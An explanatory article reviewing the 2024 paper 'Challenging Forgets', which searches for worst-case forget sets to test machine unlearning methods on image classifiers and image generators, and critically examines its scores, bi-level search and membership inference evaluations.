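# Worst-case forget sets: testing machine unlearning on the data that is hardest to forget

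## How unlearning is scored, and why the choice of forget set matters

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a model trained on them. A neural network's weights hold details of individual examples along with general patterns, so deleting the files is not enough. Interest in the problem began with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for their data to be deleted, which raises the question of what to do about a model trained on it.

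Later work used unlearning for other purposes. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) treat privacy, biased data and mislabelled data as separate applications with separate goals. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested unlearning as a defence against data poisoning. They gave a tenth of the training images a small patch and a false label, so that the trained model gave the attacker's answer whenever the patch appeared. Unlearning the poisoned images made the attack work less often, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used unlearning to make an image generator produce less nudity.

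*Challenging Forgets* tests such methods by searching for the examples that are hardest to forget. Most earlier tests on image classifiers had picked the examples to unlearn at random or taken a whole class. Chongyu Fan, Jiancheng Liu, Alfred Hero and Sijia Liu, of Michigan State University, the University of Michigan and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, released the paper in March 2024, and it appeared at that year's European Conference on Computer Vision.

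### Retraining and its cheaper substitutes

The examples to unlearn form the forget set, and all the other training examples form the retain set. One method that is certain to work, known in the literature as Retrain, is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set only. The forget set cannot influence the new model because it was not used in training. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) still describes Retrain as the "gold standard". However, Retrain is slow. In Fan and colleagues' SalUn paper, it took 43 minutes on a small image classifier, while a simple alternative took under two and a half. Fully retraining a large model after each deletion request is infeasible.

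Approximate unlearning is the name for any cheaper procedure that edits the existing model so that it resembles the Retrain model. Most such procedures fit one formula. They look for the weights θ that minimise

retain loss(θ) + λ × forget loss(θ)

A loss is a number that grows as the model does worse at some task. The retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and minimising it keeps the model useful. The forget loss is low when the model no longer fits the forget set, and the weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much it counts. When λ is zero, the formula is just further training on the retain set. One common forget loss is the training loss on the forget set with a minus sign in front, so that minimising it drives the model away from the true labels. Another common method is to give the forget-set examples false labels and train on those.

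Fan and colleagues test nine approximate methods. Five of them leave the labels alone:

- FT (fine-tuning) continues training the original model on the retain set and counts on the forget set fading in the process.
- EU-k resets the last k layers of the network to random values and trains them afresh on the retain set.
- CF-k also trains only the last k layers on the retain set, but starts from their existing values.
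- SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and to depart from them on the forget set.
- ℓ1-sparse is fine-tuning with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes the unimportant ones towards zero.

The other four are relabelling-based:

- RL (random labelling) gives each forget-set example a random wrong label and trains on the result.
- BS (boundary shrink) gives each forget-set example the label of the nearest wrong class.
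- BE (boundary expanding) moves the forget-set examples into a temporary extra class and then removes that class from the network.
- SalUn applies random labelling, but only to the weights that most affect the loss on the forget set.

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, by Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), proposed EU-k and CF-k as simple baselines. *Challenging Forgets* sets k to 1, so both methods modify only one layer. Kurmanji and colleagues developed SCRUB, and the two boundary methods come from *Boundary Unlearning* (2023). Jiancheng Liu and Sijia Liu helped develop both ℓ1-sparse and SalUn, so the test covers their own earlier work.

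### Four scores and a gap

The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes performance on the forgotten data as a widely used and intuitive check of whether unlearning has worked, and lists others, such as comparing the model's outputs before and after. Fan and colleagues use four scores from Jia and colleagues, all expressed as percentages. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, with 1,000 in the forget set and 9,000 in the retain set, and another 2,000 images are used for testing.

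Unlearning accuracy (UA) is one minus the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set. If the model still classifies 950 of the 1,000 forgotten images correctly, UA is 5%.

The MIA score comes from a membership inference attack, which uses a small second model to predict whether an example was in the training data. Jia and colleagues train this model on equal numbers of retain-set and test examples, using the unlearned model's confidence on each example as input. They then run it on the forget set. The MIA score is the percentage of forget-set examples it classifies as not in the training data, so 130 out of 1,000 gives a score of 13.

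Remaining accuracy (RA) is accuracy on the retain set, so a model that gets 8,910 of 9,000 retain examples right has an RA of 99%. Testing accuracy (TA) is accuracy on the test set, so 1,860 right out of 2,000 is a TA of 93%.

UA and the MIA score should be as close as possible to Retrain's, and Jia and colleagues warn that a higher UA is "not necessarily better". A model that was not trained on a particular photograph of a frog will usually still classify it correctly, because it was trained on thousands of others. When Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training data from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, Retrain had a UA of only 5.28%, close to its test error rate of 5.62%. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) points out that when the forget set is a random sample, a correctly unlearned model should do as well on it as on test data, so a method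 that pushes forget-set accuracy far below test accuracy is moving the model away from Retrain. This can also harm privacy because, as Kurmanji and colleagues note, conspicuously bad performance on an example can reveal that someone asked for its removal.

The average gap puts this target into a single number. It is the mean absolute difference between a method and Retrain over the four scores, and smaller is better. With invented figures:

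| | UA | MIA score | RA | TA | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 6 | 15 | 100 | 94 | 0 |
| Method A | 5 | 13 | 99 | 93 | (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.25 |
| Method B | 30 | 55 | 99 | 93 | (24 + 40 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 16.5 |

Method B has "forgotten" far more and is much the worse of the two.

The average gap can be misleading because two of its four parts hardly change. On random forget sets in Fan and colleagues' experiments, CF-k ended with a UA of 0.02, so the model still classified practically every forgotten image correctly. Yet its average gap was 4.36, slightly better than random labelling's 4.38 and well ahead of boundary shrink's 6.84. A gap of about 4.4 is therefore roughly what a method gets on this benchmark for forgetting nothing. The MIA score can also be unstable. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) reports that adding or dropping a few of the examples used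 to train the attack could swing the score from 0 to 100 per cent.

Not everyone accepts Retrain as the target. For biased data, Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error on the forget set, since the model should never reproduce those labels. Goel and colleagues object that a network with random weights contains no information about the forget set, yet would score poorly in any comparison with one particular retrained model. The objection is logically sound, but a random network is also useless, and for deletion requests nobody has a better reference point than the model that would have existed without the data.

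### The case against random forget sets

Fan and colleagues argue that choosing the forget set at random makes comparisons between unlearning methods unfair, because the scores vary with the draw. They also argue that a random draw cannot show how a method performs in the worst case.

For the first complaint, their most striking figure is SCRUB's. Over ten trials with random forget sets, each a tenth of CIFAR-10, its UA averaged 12.42 with a standard deviation of 19.82. A spread wider than the average makes the average nearly meaningless. But it is doubtful that the choice of images caused it. SCRUB's accuracy on the retain set and the test set swung by 18 to 20 points as well, and the forget set should have little to do with those. The means and standard deviations are just what one would get if nine runs went normally and one collapsed to about 30 per cent accuracy on everything. That is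 a reconstruction from the summary figures and not a reported result, but it fits what Kurmanji and colleagues say about their own method: its two aims pull against each other, and the loss oscillates during training. (On the other side, SCRUB's spread does vanish on the worst-case sets.)

For the steadier methods, UA varied little between random forget sets, with a standard deviation of 0.39 for fine-tuning, 0.14 for SalUn and 0.33 for Retrain. Retrain's figure is about what sampling noise alone would produce. If a model misclassifies about 5 per cent of unseen images, its error rate on a random 5,000 of them will vary by about 0.3 points from one draw to the next. Smaller forget sets give noisier scores. With 1 per cent of the data in the forget set, the standard deviation for fine-tuning rose to 2.74.

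*RULER* (2026) found the same pattern when it repeated its experiments on ten datasets with five newly drawn forget sets each. On one of its measures, the standard deviation between draws reached 0.112 for sets of at most 12 examples, but was at most 0.015 for sets of 1,000 or more. One person's deletion request is usually near the small end of that range, so the draw matters much more there than for the 5,000-image sets that *Challenging Forgets* mostly uses.

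The evidence for the complaint is stronger in language models. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared two unlearning methods, NPO and GradDiff, on randomly chosen samples. NPO did clearly better on most of them, but GradDiff did better on some. *OFMU* (2025) found that the ranking of the same two methods changed across five random forget sets from TOFU, a benchmark for language-model unlearning. But it ran each set only once, so some of the variation may be training noise.

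Scores also vary between papers in a way that no choice of forget set will fix. Three papers that share two authors report results for fine-tuning on the same dataset and network, with random forget sets of the same size. The average gap is 2.74 in Jia and colleagues, 3.78 in the SalUn paper and 2.00 in *Challenging Forgets*. For boundary shrink, it is 2.67 in the SalUn paper and 6.84 in *Challenging Forgets*. Each figure is an average over ten trials, and Retrain's UA stays between 5.24 and 5.41 across the papers, so the random choice of forget sets is unlikely to explain the differences. Different learning rates are a more likely explanation.

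The second complaint is much stronger. A random set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images contains, on average, about 264 that Retrain gets wrong. The chance of drawing a set with none is practically zero, but the search in *Challenging Forgets* finds such sets. Drawing more random sets would only make the estimate of the average more precise. There is also no reason to expect real deletion requests to resemble the average random set. Poisoned images share a patch, biased images share a bias, and the people who ask for deletion are not a random sample of a company's users.

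Adversarial tests of unlearning existed before 2024, but most of them attacked the model after unlearning. A membership inference attack (MIA) checks the model's outputs for traces of the forgotten examples. For image generators, researchers search for adversarial prompts that bring back a picture the model should no longer produce. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) does something similar for language models. It rephrases each question about the forgotten material, or puts unrelated examples in front of it, and counts the model as remembering if it answers any version correctly. Standard tests understated what a model retained by up to 43 per cent. All of these methods take the forget set as given. Fan and colleagues instead search for a forget set that is hard to unlearn, and can then apply any score to the result, including the MIA score.

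Two years earlier, Goel and colleagues also thought random forget sets were a weak test, because nobody knows what a random handful of images has taught a model. To give the model a known error to unlearn, they swapped the labels of images from two classes, trained on the altered data and asked each method to unlearn the swapped images. A method failed if the model still confused the two classes. That test requires altering the training data, whereas *Challenging Forgets* leaves the data unchanged and searches for the examples that are hardest to forget. The search is large because the number of ways to pick 5,000 images out of CIFAR-10's 50,000 has about 7,000 digits.

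## Finding a worst-case forget set

There are too many possible forget sets to try them all, so Fan and colleagues turn the choice into an optimization problem they can approach with gradient descent. The problem is difficult because how hard a set is to forget depends on the model that unlearning produces, which itself depends on the forget set.

Bi-level optimization handles problems like this one, where one optimization problem is nested inside another. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023), a tutorial that Sijia Liu co-wrote, relates it to a game between a leader and a follower. The leader moves first, knowing how the follower will respond, and the follower then makes the best reply. Here, the leader chooses the forget set that the follower will be least able to unlearn, and the follower unlearns it as well as it can.

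Other researchers have used the same tool to do the unlearning itself. *BLUR* (2025), a method for language models, keeps the forget set fixed and searches the weights that minimise the forget loss for those with the lowest retain loss.

### The two levels

Each training example i gets a selection weight w_i, which is 1 if the example is in the forget set and 0 if it is in the retain set. For a forget set of m examples, the selection weights must add up to m. The training loss on example i is ℓ_i(θ), where θ is the model's weights.

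The lower level produces the unlearned model θ_u(w), which minimises

Σ [(1 − w_i) ℓ_i(θ) − w_i ℓ_i(θ)]

This is the general formula for approximate unlearning with λ = 1 and the negative of the training loss as the forget loss. Fan and colleagues describe it as based on fine-tuning, although the FT method in their comparison has no forget loss. Each example's loss has a coefficient of 1 − 2w_i, which is +1 for examples in the retain set and −1 for those in the forget set.

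The upper level chooses w to minimise

Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ_u(w)) + γ Σ w_i²

The first sum is the unlearned model's total loss on the forget set. When it is low, the model still fits the examples it should have forgotten, so minimising it makes unlearning look as bad as possible. Reversing the sign of this sum turns the search into one for an easiest-case forget set.

The second sum is a penalty with strength γ ≥ 0. Fan and colleagues say that it makes the optimization more stable and encourages sparse weights, meaning that most are zero. The claim about sparsity looks wrong. For numbers with a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal, so the penalty spreads the weights out. At the value they use, γ = 0.0001, the penalty makes little difference.

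### Why the exact gradient is costly

To improve w by gradient descent, one needs to know how the upper-level objective changes when a single w_i goes up slightly. There is a direct effect, because the loss on example i now counts for more. There is also an indirect effect. Changing w_i changes the lower-level problem, so unlearning ends at a different model, and the loss on every other example in the forget set changes too. The derivative of θ_u with respect to w, known as the implicit gradient, carries this indirect effect:

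full gradient = direct part + implicit gradient × gradient of the upper-level objective with respect to θ

One way to compute the implicit gradient uses the fact that the slope of the lower-level loss is zero at its minimum. This requires inverting the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of that loss. ResNet-18, the image classifier in most of the experiments, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* describes four ways to approximate the calculation. The one that needs the least computation is to assume that the second derivatives of the original lower-level loss are zero.

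The formula also needs the lower-level problem to have a single solution. The tutorial mostly ensures this by assuming that the lower-level loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with one lowest point. Neural networks do not satisfy that assumption. In this problem there may be no lowest point, because the training loss has no upper limit and the model can keep lowering the objective by making its predictions on the forget set worse. In practice, θ_u is whatever parameters the model has when the unlearning procedure stops.

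Gradient unrolling, the approach Fan and colleagues take, accepts this. It runs the lower-level training for a fixed number of steps and differentiates through each of them. With ordinary gradient descent, every step would still add second-derivative terms. They avoid these terms by using sign-based gradient descent (signSGD), which ignores the size of the gradient and keeps only its sign:

θ_j = θ_{j−1} − β × sign(gradient at θ_{j−1})

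Each step moves every weight in the network up or down by exactly β. If the gradient for one weight is 0.37, and a small increase in some w_i would make it 0.36, the weight moves down by β in both cases. Only a change big enough to flip the gradient's sign would alter the step. The derivative of each step with respect to w is therefore zero almost everywhere. The network's starting weights do not depend on w either, so the whole implicit gradient is zero.

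This is correct as calculus, but the unlearned model still depends on the forget set, just as a staircase goes up even though it is flat at nearly every point. If a thousand images move from one set to the other, many signs will flip. The simplification throws away advance information about how examples affect each other, such as whether adding one frog to the forget set makes the other frogs in it harder to recognise. The search can pick up such effects only when it trains again with the new weights.

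In a min-max problem, where the two levels have exactly opposite objectives, the implicit gradient can be ignored because it is multiplied by a gradient that is zero at the lower-level solution. This reasoning doesn't apply here, because the lower level also includes the retain loss.

An implicit gradient of zero had also come up in adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered to fool it. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021) showed that a popular fast method amounts to bi-level optimization with a sign operation in the lower level and an implicit gradient of zero. According to the paper, it is "no longer clear" whether such a method still reduces the upper-level objective enough. The paper's alternative drops the sign operation and keeps the implicit gradient. On CIFAR-10, under the stronger of two attack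 settings, accuracy rose from 21.83 to 27.69 per cent on attacked images and from 44.15 to 68.16 per cent on ordinary images. The change of lower-level problem may account for some of that gain, but the result is still a reason to test whether the implicit gradient can be ignored.

### What the search actually does

Without the implicit gradient, the gradient for w_i is just

ℓ_i(θ_u) + 2γ w_i

With γ at 0.0001, the second term is at most 0.0002, so in practice the gradient is the loss on example i. Despite the two-level formulation, the search just alternates between training a model and shifting weight to the examples where that model has a low loss.

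Gradient descent changes weights by small amounts, so Fan and colleagues let each weight w_i take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. After each gradient step, the weights no longer add up to m, and some may have left that range. A projection then replaces them with the nearest weights that satisfy both conditions. It shifts every weight by the same amount, then sets any below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. A simple numerical search finds the shift that makes the resulting weights add up to m.

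Suppose the forget set must contain two of five examples. Each weight starts at 0.4, the step size is 0.1, and γ is zero.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after unlearning | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Starting weight | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| After the gradient step | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.40 |
| After projection | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 2.00 |

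The gradient step subtracts a tenth of each example's loss from its weight. This leaves the total weight 0.6 too low, so the projection adds 0.12 to each weight. As a result, A, B and C, whose losses are below the average of 1.2, gain weight, while D and E, whose losses are above it, lose weight.

If the losses stayed the same, a second step would give 0.62, 0.58, 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. A third step would push E below zero, so the projection would set E to 0 and shift the other four until the total was 2 again, giving 0.71, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.14.

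The losses change because the search retrains the model after each step. In the lower-level objective, all five examples started with a coefficient of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. After one step, A's coefficient is −0.02 and E's is 0.52, so the next round of training emphasizes E and practically ignores A. A then gains weight if its loss stays low anyway, and loses weight if its loss rises sharply. This feedback should distinguish the search from ranking the examples by loss once.

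Fan and colleagues run 20 upper-level steps with a step size of 0.001. Before each step, they train the lower-level model for ten epochs (passes through the training data). They report that the upper level typically converges within the 20 steps. They then take the m examples with the largest weights as the worst-case forget set.

The search takes 200 epochs of training in all, and a single Retrain run takes 182, so the whole search needs about as much training as checking one candidate forget set by retraining. It isn't guaranteed to find the worst-case set, because the gradient is approximate, the problem may have many local solutions, and the final step turns fractional weights into a yes or no for each example. Only experiments can show how close the result is to the worst case.

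### Choosing classes or prompts

To find the classes that are hardest to forget, Fan and colleagues give one weight to each class instead of each example, and replace the loss on an example with the average loss over the class. They used this method to choose 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They counted a class as removed when 90 per cent of its images were deleted, because deleting all of them would leave the network with an output for which it had no data.

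For image generators, each weight belongs to a text prompt. The experiments use Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, estimating the noise at each step. The upper-level loss is the average squared difference between the unlearned model's noise estimates for a prompt and those of the original model. A small difference means the unlearned model still produces much the same picture. The lower level uses Erased Stable Diffusion, an existing method for removing a concept from the model, and has no retain loss. The prompts combine ten objects with ten painting styles, as in dogs in the style of Van Gogh. The forget set contains ten of the 100 combinations, so there are about 17 trillion possible sets.

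The prompt version measures how much unlearning has changed the model. For single images, the search measures whether the model still answers correctly, which a model can do even for an image it never trained on.

Fan and colleagues also used much gentler unlearning in the final test than in the search for prompts. Both used 1,000 iterations, but the learning rate was 0.00001 in the search and 0.0000003 when they unlearned the chosen prompts.

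### Checking the chosen sets

Fan and colleagues first checked the chosen images with Retrain. This is a reasonable test of the shortcuts, because Retrain uses ordinary gradient descent and trains for 182 epochs. If the chosen images were hard only for briefly trained sign-based models, it would show here. The figures are averages over ten trials on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18:

| Share of data in the forget set | UA, random | UA, worst-case | MIA score, random | MIA score, worst-case | TA, random | TA, worst-case |
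|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85 | 0.00 | 12.89 | 0.00 | 93.17 | 93.45 |
| 5% | 5.92 | 0.00 | 13.00 | 0.02 | 94.51 | 94.67 |
| 10% | 5.28 | 0.00 | 12.86 | 0.00 | 94.38 | 94.66 |
| 20% | 5.76 | 0.00 | 14.34 | 0.03 | 94.04 | 94.60 |

With a tenth of the data in the forget set, Retrain correctly classifies every image the search selects, without having trained on any of them. Its UA is therefore zero, the lowest possible value, so no other choice of images could be worse by this score. The membership inference attack also wrongly judges all of them to be training data.

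A UA of zero means that the remaining 90 per cent of the data is enough for Retrain to classify the chosen images correctly, not that Retrain has failed. The model also performs well on other data, with RA at practically 100 per cent and TA slightly higher than after removing random images. These results are consistent with the search picking typical, easily recognised images.

Fan and colleagues also consider it an advantage that scores vary less between trials with worst-case sets than with random sets. Here that is mostly because the worst-case score is always zero, the lowest possible value.

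The comparison is also only with random sets, so it does not show that the bi-level search beats a simpler method, such as training one model and taking the images with the lowest loss. Fan and colleagues searched for larger and larger forget sets and found that Retrain's UA stayed at zero for sets of up to 34 per cent of the training data. They add that any subset of such a set is also a worst-case set, which would mean that many worst-case sets exist. The claim is plausible, because a model that classifies all of these images correctly without training on them should do no worse when some are returned to its training data.

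There are therefore a great many worst-case sets. The number of ways to pick a tenth of CIFAR-10 from within that 34 per cent has more than 4,000 digits. All of these sets should have a UA of about zero, so UA cannot rank them. The loss after unlearning could rank them, and the search minimises that loss, but the checks on the chosen sets measure UA.

In another check, Fan and colleagues fixed the forget set at 34 per cent of the data and varied the share drawn from the worst-case set, filling the rest with random images. Retrain's UA fell as the worst-case share rose. They conclude that including any part of the worst-case set makes unlearning harder, but averaging alone would produce the same trend. If random images have a UA of about 6 and worst-case images a UA of 0, a half-and-half mixture should have a UA of about 3, even if neither half affects the other.

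The transfer checks are more informative. Fan and colleagues chose forget sets using four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19), then ran Retrain on networks other than the one used to choose the set. UA was well below its level for random sets. The difficulty therefore comes largely from the images rather than the particular network, at least among these four, which are all fairly conventional convolutional networks.

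They also swapped the unlearning method inside the search. Searches using FT, ℓ1-sparse, random labelling and SalUn all found sets with a lower UA than random ones, including when a different method then did the unlearning. With random labelling in the lower level, Retrain's UA on the chosen set was 0.02 and its MIA score was 0.16, almost the same as with the standard search. The choice among these methods seems to matter little, which would make sense if each search mostly collects images that any reasonably trained model gets right. The searches may still choose different images, because when a third of the data qualifies, two searches could each find a set with a UA of zero and have no images in common.

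Fan and colleagues have published lists of the chosen images, so anyone can reuse the results without running the search. One CIFAR-10 list has 4,500 entries, a tenth of 45,000, so the researchers presumably held back 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation.

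## How ten unlearning methods scored

Retrain classifies every image in the worst-case sets correctly, so a good approximate method should do the same. Fan and colleagues tested all nine approximate methods on random and worst-case forget sets, again using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 with a tenth of the data in the forget set. Each method ran for ten epochs with a tuned learning rate. The figures date from 2024 and are averages over ten trials. The last four columns give each method's distance from Retrain on each score for the worst-case sets, and the worst-case average gap is the mean of those four distances.

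| Method | Average gap, random | Average gap, worst-case | UA | MIA score | RA | TA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-k | 4.36 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.35 | 1.88 |
| FT | 2.00 | 1.37 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 2.37 | 3.08 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 2.31 | 1.72 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 3.07 | 3.70 |
| EU-k | 4.04 | 3.28 | 0.68 | 5.02 | 2.83 | 4.58 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 | 0.96 | 96.43 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
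| RL | 4.38 | 24.88 | 1.93 | 96.70 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| BE | 4.28 | 34.70 | 19.47 | 81.45 | 18.65 | 19.25 |
| BS | 6.84 | 37.22 | 29.75 | 74.88 | 21.66 | 22.59 |

The ranking changes almost completely between random and worst-case forget sets. SalUn has the smallest gap on random sets but drops to sixth on worst-case sets. CF-k rises from sixth to first, and SCRUB from last to second. All five methods that don't change the labels move closer to Retrain, while the four relabelling-based methods move far from it.

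### Methods that leave the labels alone

CF-k comes first because it hardly changes the model, which counted against it on random sets. On worst-case sets, Retrain has a UA of zero, and so does almost any model trained on the images. The original model should therefore score about the same as CF-k without any unlearning.

Retrain never trained on the worst-case set, yet it has the same low UA and MIA scores as the methods in this group. On these sets, neither score can be used to distinguish complete forgetting from no forgetting. Fan and colleagues nevertheless interpret the low scores as a sign that the methods did not properly erase the set's influence.

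For SCRUB, FT and ℓ1-sparse, at least 98 per cent of the worst-case gap comes from accuracy on the remaining data (RA) and the test data (TA). FT's test accuracy is about 3 points below Retrain's on both worst-case and random forget sets. So the ranking of these three methods mostly reflects how much ordinary accuracy they lose during ten epochs of further training.

### Relabelling-based methods

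On CIFAR-10, SalUn's gap of 24.51 comes almost entirely from the MIA score, which accounts for 96.43 of the 98.04 points in the sum of its four differences. RL's gap also comes almost entirely from MIA. Averaging only the other three differences gives SalUn a gap of 0.54 and RL a gap of 0.93, which puts them second and third, behind CF-k.

BE and BS fail on all four. They misclassify 19 and 30 per cent of the forget set, respectively, while Retrain classifies all of it correctly. They also lose around 20 points of accuracy on both the retain set and the test set.

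SalUn's model classifies 99 per cent of the forgotten images correctly, yet the membership inference attack labels 96 per cent of them as not in the training data. This is probably because the attack uses the model's confidence. After training on a wrong label for a picture of a frog, the model may still rank "frog" first, but with less confidence than it has for the frogs in the retain set. In an extreme case, with 1 per cent of the data in the forget set, RL's model classified every forgotten image correctly and still had an MIA score of 84.37.

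Fan and colleagues say that relabelling-based methods "offer a *false* sense of unlearning effectiveness" on worst-case sets. They attribute this to the methods explicitly contradicting the true labels, which can greatly change the model's behaviour when the forget set consists mainly of common cases. SalUn's MIA score is 96 while Retrain's is 0, so SalUn has made the model unsure about images that it would have recognised easily without ever training on them. Someone who saw only SalUn's score would conclude that it had forgotten nearly everything.

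RL already had this problem on random sets, where its MIA score was 28.02 and Retrain's was 12.86. SalUn's score on random sets was 16.19, much closer to Retrain's, so testing only on random sets would have missed its failure.

### What the MIA score can show

The attack behind the MIA score detects membership poorly. Retrain has not trained on any image in the forget set, so a perfect attack would give it a score of 100. But the attack wrongly labels 87 per cent of the images in random forget sets as training data, and all of the images in worst-case sets. It mostly separates confident predictions from less confident ones.

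We therefore can't conclude from a score of zero that the forget set still influences the model, or from a score of 96 that it no longer does. But the 96-point difference between SalUn and Retrain is strong evidence that their models respond very differently to the forgotten images.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of attack the "most naive approach". The attack's main weakness is applying the same rule to every example. An easy image gets a confident prediction whether or not the model trained on it, and a strange image may get an unconfident prediction even if the model trained on it.

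Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, instead built an attack with a separate decision rule for each example. For each image, they collected 128 models that had trained on it and then unlearned it, and 128 that had never trained on it. They recorded each model's confidence in the correct answer and fitted a bell curve to each group. To attack a new model, they checked which curve better matched its confidence on that image. High confidence on an easy image no longer counts as evidence of membership, because both curves for that image are centered on high confidence.

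Hayes and colleagues started with 256 ResNet-18 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per model, each with 200 images from a single class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. They then compared their per-example attack with the strongest attack they could find that uses one rule for all examples. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78 per cent of the time. After SCRUB or ℓ1-sparse, the single-rule attack's accuracy fell below 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The per-example attack beat guessing by a margin two to three times as large.

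Hayes and colleagues also found that CF-k, at the setting they used, did little to reduce the risk of detection for most forgotten images. This fits the view that CF-k tops the worst-case table by barely changing the model. However, the unlearning methods ranked in a similar order under both attacks, so an attack that takes less compute may still be good enough for comparing methods.

These results do not carry over directly to *Challenging Forgets*. Hayes and colleagues did not test relabelling-based methods, and they drew their forget sets at random from one class. Their models also reached only 73 per cent accuracy on test data, compared with about 94 per cent for Fan and colleagues' Retrain models. Membership is usually easier to detect when a model does much better on its training data than on new data.

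Naderloui and colleagues argue that even the per-example attack understates how much can leak, partly because it targets random examples. They also separate two questions that a single MIA score combines: whether an attacker can tell an unlearned example from one the model never trained on, and whether the model's output on an example looks like that of an unlearned model or a retrained one. A method can do well on the first and badly on the second.

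### Whether over-forgetting matters

Over-forgetting, or doing worse on the forget set than Retrain does, can reveal which examples someone wanted removed, as Kurmanji and colleagues warned. Hayes and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 100 random strings and then unlearned them. With one simple unlearning method, their attack became less accurate for two epochs, then improved. By the tenth epoch, it was as accurate as before unlearning because the model's loss on the strings had become conspicuously high.

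Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) give more direct evidence on relabelling in *Unmerge*. On random subsets of CIFAR-100 images, a membership attack was 84 to 88 per cent accurate against models unlearned with RL or SalUn, compared with 63 to 68 per cent against retrained models. They write that the two methods score well "only by marking the forget set".

Tang and colleagues also compared the models' internal features after unlearning whole groups of classes. In a retrained model, the features of forgotten images largely mix with those of retained images. Relabelling left the two sets of features further apart than in the original model, so in this respect it moved the model away from Retrain. They were promoting a competing method, but their result supports Fan and colleagues' finding and does not depend on the MIA score from *Challenging Forgets*.

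Unlearning can also affect the privacy of people who did not ask for deletion, and none of the four scores measures this effect. With one method that Hayes and colleagues tested, their attack became more successful on nearly 70 per cent of the retain set. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for Retrain. An existing attack identified 80 per cent of retained CIFAR-10 images as training data before retraining and 91 per cent after. This is weaker evidence, because the percentage would also rise if the attack had started to label more images of every kind as training data.

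### Other datasets, networks and set sizes

Fan and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. They also repeated it on CIFAR-10 with two other networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They left SCRUB out of these tests. Each cell gives the average gap on random sets, then on worst-case sets, with a tenth of the data in the forget set:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
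|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-k | 18.36 → 0.32 | 19.90 → 5.75 | 4.18 → 0.01 | 4.62 → 0.05 |
| FT | 10.28 → 4.85 | 15.80 → 2.50 | 1.82 → 1.29 | 2.55 → 1.57 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 10.84 → 6.40 | 15.46 → 2.66 | 2.53 → 0.91 | 2.32 → 1.41 |
| EU-k | 18.90 → 9.44 | 20.30 → 6.98 | 4.02 → 4.04 | 12.54 → 9.40 |
| SalUn | 8.92 → 35.38 | 11.13 → 16.77 | 3.11 → 24.04 | 2.22 → 25.10 |
| RL | 17.79 → 42.00 | 9.21 → 23.03 | 8.73 → 24.44 | 1.67 → 25.06 |
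| BE | 20.76 → 27.98 | 29.89 → 41.90 | 3.52 → 23.41 | 11.01 → 41.06 |
| BS | 16.49 → 22.08 | 22.64 → 26.52 | 2.76 → 19.02 | 5.01 → 39.62 |

The gap grows in all 16 comparisons for relabelling-based methods. It shrinks in 15 of the 16 comparisons for the other methods and hardly changes in the remaining one, EU-k on ResNet-50.

The evidence against relabelling is stronger on CIFAR-100, where accuracy alone shows the failure. Retrain misclassifies 0.13 per cent of the worst-case set, SalUn 45 per cent and RL 63 per cent. All the SalUn and RL scores on this dataset have a standard deviation of 0.00, even for random sets, so each probably comes from a single run.

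On Tiny ImageNet, SalUn's UA is almost the same for random sets (26.18) as for worst-case sets (25.84), while Retrain's falls from 36.40 to 0.78. SalUn raises the error rate on the forget set to about 26% whichever images are in it, which, compared with Retrain, is too little forgetting for a random set and far too much for a worst-case one.

For methods that don't change the labels, random sets are a harder test than worst-case sets. FT's UA on random Tiny ImageNet sets is 14.41, far below Retrain's 36.40, so the model still recognises many images it should not. On the worst-case sets both figures are below 1, so they don't reveal this failure.

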